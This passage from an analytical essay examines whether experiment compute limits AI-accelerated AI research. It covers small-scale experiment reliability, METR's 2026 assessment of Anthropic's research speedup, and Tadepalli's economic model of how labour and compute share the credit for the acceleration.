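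The results are less clear for compute-independent advances. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, had a multiplier of 1.84× in the smaller model and 1.42× in the larger. The paper's multipliers for the larger model are also partly inconsistent with its losses. Sparse attention has a multiplier of 0.96×, but it reached a lower loss than the basic design in the same number of steps, so its multiplier should be above 1.

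If many advances depend on scale, larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even an awful implementation of a transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. A company whose compute stopped growing would lose this advantage. But Forethought thinks the overall effect on a software intelligence explosion could go either way, because many undiscovered methods might work at the scale where compute stops growing.

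### Optimisers and their settings

Small tests of optimisers often identify the best one but exaggerate its advantage. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimisers at four model sizes. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at about 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. The gain at the larger size is far below the roughly twofold gain in the 2025 *Muon* paper, and suggests that Muon's advantage could be small at frontier scale. However, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models instead of tuning them directly.

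They also found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times during training, as the learning rate falls. Davidson's researchers hoped to save compute by stopping unpromising experiments early, but a company that does this may stop the one that would have ended with the best result. Rankings can be stable over a short range of model sizes. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same order at 124 and 210 million parameters.

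Many apparent gains come from a badly tuned baseline. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. Its multiplier over ordinary Muon was 1.52× when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03× after Xin tuned both. The remaining difference grew as the models went from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, so a test at the smallest size would have overrated the method before tuning and perhaps underrated it afterwards.

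In the same experiment, a rule for extrapolating settings, fitted to the two smaller sizes, overshot the best value at the third by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Using the predicted values would have raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, compared with a difference of only 0.005 between the two tuned methods. Xin had only one run per setting at the two larger sizes, so the trend with size is tentative.

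Thorough tuning uses up much of the compute that small models save. *Small-Scale Experiments* needed 256 settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law, and found no usable law with 4 or 16. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so 256 of the small runs take a quarter as much as the large one. At 4 million parameters, 256 runs would take only 0.4% of the large run's compute, but the researchers would have to extrapolate much further.

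The researchers tested their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether to put normalisation layers before or after the main calculations in each part of a transformer. Using the compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs, they found that putting them before works better at the sizes they tested. The forecast for far larger sizes depends on whether the two designs are assumed to have the same floor. If they do, putting the layers before stays ahead, but if each has its own, putting them after eventually wins. The researchers already knew the accepted answer, so this is weaker evidence than a successful blind prediction would be.

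### Training data

Small experiments are less reliable for choosing data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models' results was below 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Using very low learning rates in the small runs raised this correlation considerably, so better design can partly make up for an experiment's small size.

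Small experiments can also mispredict how many times a model should see the same data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), extrapolating from models with 35 and 50 million parameters predicted that 24 passes through the data would be best for a model with 80 million, which is only 60% larger than the 50-million model. The best number was 8. Eight passes also beat 16 in all twelve comparisons at 520 million parameters.

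Filtering training data may have opposite effects at small and large scales. Forethought cites research in which removing low-quality data helps models trained with little compute, but with enough compute it is best not to filter. Changing the data also breaks the usual link between a model's loss and its abilities, so *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends its approach only for changes to the model.

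### The compute behind published methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up the experiments that introduced 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of the methods, the experiments used no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, so a company with 10²⁷ operations for experiments could repeat them all about 25 million times.

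The compute used per method grew about 2.5× a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. Experiments have therefore shrunk by nearly 40% a year relative to training runs, which supports Davidson's suggestion that companies can learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the largest run's compute.

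However, these methods are a selected sample. Barnett counts only the compute in the paper that introduced each method, which leaves out unreported failures and later tests at scale. Muon, for example, looked good in runs that took seconds or hours, but needed changes before it worked in large language models. A method that fails its first small test may never be published, even if it would have worked at scale. The data therefore show that many valuable methods can pass a small test, but not how many fail one. They also leave out private discoveries at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

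### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the model's success rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s).

R₀ is the success rate at the start and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Early results mainly show how fast a recipe learns, while the ceiling becomes clear only later. A recipe that learns quickly can therefore look best in a short trial but finish behind a slower one with a higher ceiling.

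Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study whether small experiments predict large ones, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tried individual changes in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, then tested the best combination in runs of 16,000. Some recipes that led early ended up behind. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

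That is good evidence that researchers can predict the second half of a run from the first. It is much weaker evidence about tests at a thousandth of full size, since even the 4,000-hour trials were 4% of the longest run. Reflection AI trained its language model Beam in a much larger run, using 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If a useful trial had to be 4% of that run, it would take about 280,000 chip-hours.

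Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the same results. Both fitted well but diverged at higher compute, and which one predicted better varied between training runs and benchmarks.

A very small model may be useless for such tests because it has to solve some tasks before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks improvements in reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. For now, the case for tests that use very little compute is much weaker for reinforcement learning than for optimisers.

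### Methods that need little or no training

Some improvements need no extrapolation. Nine of Barnett's 36 methods used a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same calculations more efficiently. Developers can test them by checking that the results match and timing a few steps. In the larger of the models that Sanderson and colleagues trained, for instance, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes with almost no change in loss. Testing such a method can still take many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

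Inference-time methods, such as better prompts or tools, also avoid the problem of scale, because developers can test them directly on their largest existing model. Each test requires inference compute but no training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will speed up this kind of work more than the search for new architectures, because checking the results takes less compute.

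Other post-training methods, which change a model after its main training on text, have usually needed less compute than pretraining. Testing them may therefore take less compute too, but this could change as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1 did.

Improvements that take little compute to test may also run out sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its efficiency, however many versions automated researchers try.

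## What has been observed inside AI companies in 2026

Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ use data that end in 2024, when AI did very little of the research at AI companies. By 2026, agents were writing code and running experiments there every day, so the companies' records could show how much research speeds up when cognitive labour becomes plentiful. But the companies' compute has also been growing quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much of any speedup comes from the added labour.

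The most detailed outside look at such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

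### A doubling with wide margins

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a well-defined goal. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

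The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, and including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone using only public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

Anthropic was slightly more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it described research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

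Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR says that even before redaction, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What METR says about compute

METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes.

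Training compute differs from experiment compute, however. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's reply to the assessment, METR's only other statement about research compute is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

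METR's forecast is about a company that keeps adding chips. Tadepalli accepts it because Anthropic can avoid a bottleneck by using more compute for research. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about what happens when a company can't do that, so both could be right.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If experiments need compute, a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimates that gain.

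Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. Call them g_A and g_C. If g_C stays the same and total growth doubles, software efficiency has to grow x times as fast as before, where

x × g_A + g_C = 2 × (g_A + g_C),

which gives x = 2 + g_C/g_A. If training compute had been growing half as fast as software efficiency, x is 2.5, and if the two had been growing equally fast, x is 3. Cotra's own range is also 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

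She then assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weights. With compute fixed, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so researchers have to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Several months of faster progress also use up the easier ideas, so she suggests that the productivity gain today may need to be about tenfold.

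Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But such reports are weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which he thought very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

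Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If it grew faster, the same progress required a smaller gain in productivity.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable to the company. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

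progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Here, "progress" means the pace of software progress, and "compute" means experiment compute. Both inputs are best read relative to the growth that would have kept that pace steady, since ideas get harder to find and a company needs growing inputs just to offset this.

Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive, that each unit of progress is worth V to the company, and that each unit of compute costs p. The company chooses the amount of compute, C, that maximises

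V × K^0.55 × C^0.45 − p × C.

The best choice is where one more unit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs:

0.45 × V × K^0.55 × C^(−0.55) = p.

If V and p stay the same, C has to rise in proportion to K. A company whose researchers become twice as productive therefore doubles its experiment compute, and its progress doubles. Without the extra compute, progress would rise by only 46%.

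On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the joint gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. The table shows the result, and its last column applies the shares to a doubling of the pace.

| Source of the acceleration | Share | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| More productive researchers | 44% | 1.36× |
| Extra experiment compute | 36% | 1.28× |
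| Other causes | 20% | 1.15× |
| Total | 100% | 2× |

AI's share is now below half. This doesn't show that METR was wrong, because the share depends on which scenarios are compared. In Tadepalli's model, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra compute without AI, and the pace would have been 1.15 times the old one. That comparison attributes the full 80% to AI, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. With AI but without the extra compute, the pace would have been 1.56 times the old one. This comparison is more relevant to a testing limit, and it implies that Anthropic would have lost nearly half of the extra speed without the added compute.

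The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The second condition is harder to judge if automation sped up progress partly by leading the company to buy more compute. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Tadepalli also thinks the case for regulations that restrict experiment compute is stronger if it plays a large role.

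The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. He doesn't observe it.

### The cost of the next chip

The inference also depends on the price of compute staying the same however much Anthropic uses, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips or from chips that would otherwise train models or serve customers. If the cost of one more unit rises as the company uses more, the company adds less compute and AI's share is larger.

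Suppose that this marginal cost is multiplied by m each time compute doubles, and let ε = log₂ m. The best amount of compute then rises as K^(0.55/(0.55 + ε)) instead of K. AI's share of the joint gain is

(0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε).

Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI's share of the whole acceleration.

| Marginal cost when compute doubles | Experiment compute when researchers become twice as productive | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
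|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15× | 1.7× | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5× | 1.2× | 81% | 64% |
| 4× | 1.2× | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli stresses that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling before AI got 80% of the joint gain. But a much smaller rise, anything above 15% per doubling, would overturn his main claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half.

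Anthropic's accounts suggest that the rise was larger than that, at least for a while. Compute and infrastructure cost the company 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost) puts the cost at $9.9 billion. That includes $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than similar compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. If a doubling of compute made the last chips 50% more expensive, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%.

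Earlier in the year, Anthropic couldn't get enough chips. Amodei said at the company's developer conference that it had planned for roughly tenfold growth in the first quarter, but actual growth was 80-fold at an annual rate (reported in *Anthropic CEO*). Moving chips to research in those months left fewer for paying customers, who already wanted more.

Over a longer period the cost should rise less steeply, because a company can replace expensive short-term compute with multi-year contracts. Anthropic can also move chips between uses easily. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described software that makes compute interchangeable between model development, internal work and serving customers. This supports Tadepalli's answer to another objection, that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its compute.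 For AI to get 80% of the joint gain, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. For example, if researchers had become four times as productive, it would have raised experiment compute by only about 50% instead of quadrupling it.

The weights matter at least as much as the price of chips. If marginal cost is constant, AI's share of the joint gain equals the weight of labour. Ho and Whitfill settled on a weight of one third, which would reduce AI's share of the whole acceleration to 27%. A weight of 90% would raise it to 72%, but Tadepalli considers that implausible, since AI companies appear to spend less on staff than on research compute.

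### Why the doubling says little about σ

Greenblatt's formula sets σ to 1, so it can't show whether cognitive labour replaces compute more or less easily than that. Inferring this from the observed acceleration also requires knowing how much experiment compute grew. The table shows how much more cognitive labour a company needs to double its pace of software progress, under a CES function with equal weights. "On trend" means that experiment compute grows just fast enough to keep the old pace steady, if labour does the same.

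| σ | Compute on trend | Compute 1.5× above trend | Compute 2× above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2× | 2.6× | 2× |
| 1 | 4× | 2.7× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 5.4× | 2.8× | 2× |
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | 2× |

In the last column, both inputs double, so the pace doubles whatever the value of σ. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute as much as Tadepalli expects, its acceleration is therefore compatible even with the view that thinking can't replace experiments at all. In the middle column, telling values of σ apart would require distinguishing a productivity gain of 2.6 times from one of 2.8, which staff estimates can't do because they range from 4 to 12 times.

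Only the first column would be informative. If both inputs started in balance and Anthropic doubled the pace while its experiment compute stayed on trend, σ could not be zero, and a σ of 0.7 would require productivity to rise more than fivefold. We would still know little about where the ceiling is.

The comparison also changes if research needs near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. How many of these a company can run depends on its experiment compute relative to the size of its largest training runs. If experiment compute grew faster than training compute, Anthropic could run more near-frontier experiments than before, and part of the acceleration may have come from loosening the limit described in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

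### Code, ideas or compute

Barlark repeats statements by Anthropic's staff from Tadepalli's post. These are more specific than a productivity estimate because they describe what people run short of. One researcher says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A third credits "claudification" with letting them try many more experiments at once.

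The first statement fits two earlier results. In the work of Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but not the research. In InnovationEval, good ideas were scarce even though compute was plentiful. Once agents do most of the coding, researchers notice shortages in the other things their work requires.

Whether researchers are short of ideas or compute may also depend on what they work on. Someone with ten plausible changes to an optimiser needs chips to test them, while someone looking for a successor to the transformer may have nothing worth testing. Researchers can also feel short of compute even when extra tests would add little, because each wants more chips from a shared budget and doesn't pay for them.

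Trying ten ideas instead of two uses more compute unless the tests get smaller. So the second and third statements suggest that experiment compute grew along with the use of AI, that researchers learned to manage with smaller tests, or both. Tadepalli takes the statements as a sign that labour and compute are complements. If they are, a company keeps buying compute even when its price rises steeply. He calculates that AI's share of the joint gain would then stay below 75% even if the marginal cost of compute quadrupled with each doubling. In the table above, where σ is 1, AI's share at that cost would be 85%.

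But these few remarks were chosen from about 15 interviews because they were interesting. They are good evidence that code is no longer the main constraint for some researchers, though they can't show which of the two remaining constraints is tighter across the company.

### Where the compute goes

Records of how companies divide their compute would be better evidence than remarks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing such figures regularly, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. The first figures cover one week, 13–20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

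The 12% share suggests that AI-driven projects were not yet competing with the rest of the company's research for most of its chips. If automated researchers are going to run short of compute for experiments, the shortage should become more visible as that share grows. But the figures give shares of the research budget, not its size, so they don't show whether experiment compute grew faster after AI began to speed up the researchers, which Tadepalli's argument depends on.

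The 90% estimate for OpenAI's experiments in 2024 can't be compared with these figures to show a trend, because it separates experiments from final training runs, while Anthropic divides its compute by the purpose of the work.

Total compute spending is easier to track than experiment compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. With spending growing this fast, experiment compute very likely grew too, but this doesn't confirm Tadepalli's account. Experiment compute can explain part of the acceleration only if it grew faster in 2026 than before. Steady fourfold growth would already have been part of the old trend, and some of the new chips serve customers.

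Anthropic's training runs are small relative to this spending. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. As a rough estimate, a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter spending would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ operations for experiments. This assumes a chip that costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Over three months, Anthropic could run 7 trials as large as a 10²⁶-operation training run, or 700 trials at 1% of that size.

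With 700 such trials a quarter, a company can test many ideas at a meaningful scale, so METR's forecast of no serious bottleneck in the next year is believable. The one-tenth share is invented, though, and the largest unreleased models may need much bigger runs. Such fast compute growth also hides a limit that would appear if the growth stopped.

More detailed records could settle how much experiment compute contributed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours of every job, along with its purpose, the model and the type of chip. The logs are meant for verifying a slowdown in AI development. In the paper's illustrative example, a company cuts its research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. A company that actually did this would come close to running the experiment that researchers have lacked, because its staff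 and their AI tools would stay much the same while the compute for testing ideas fell by more than two thirds. An observer could then see how much progress slowed.
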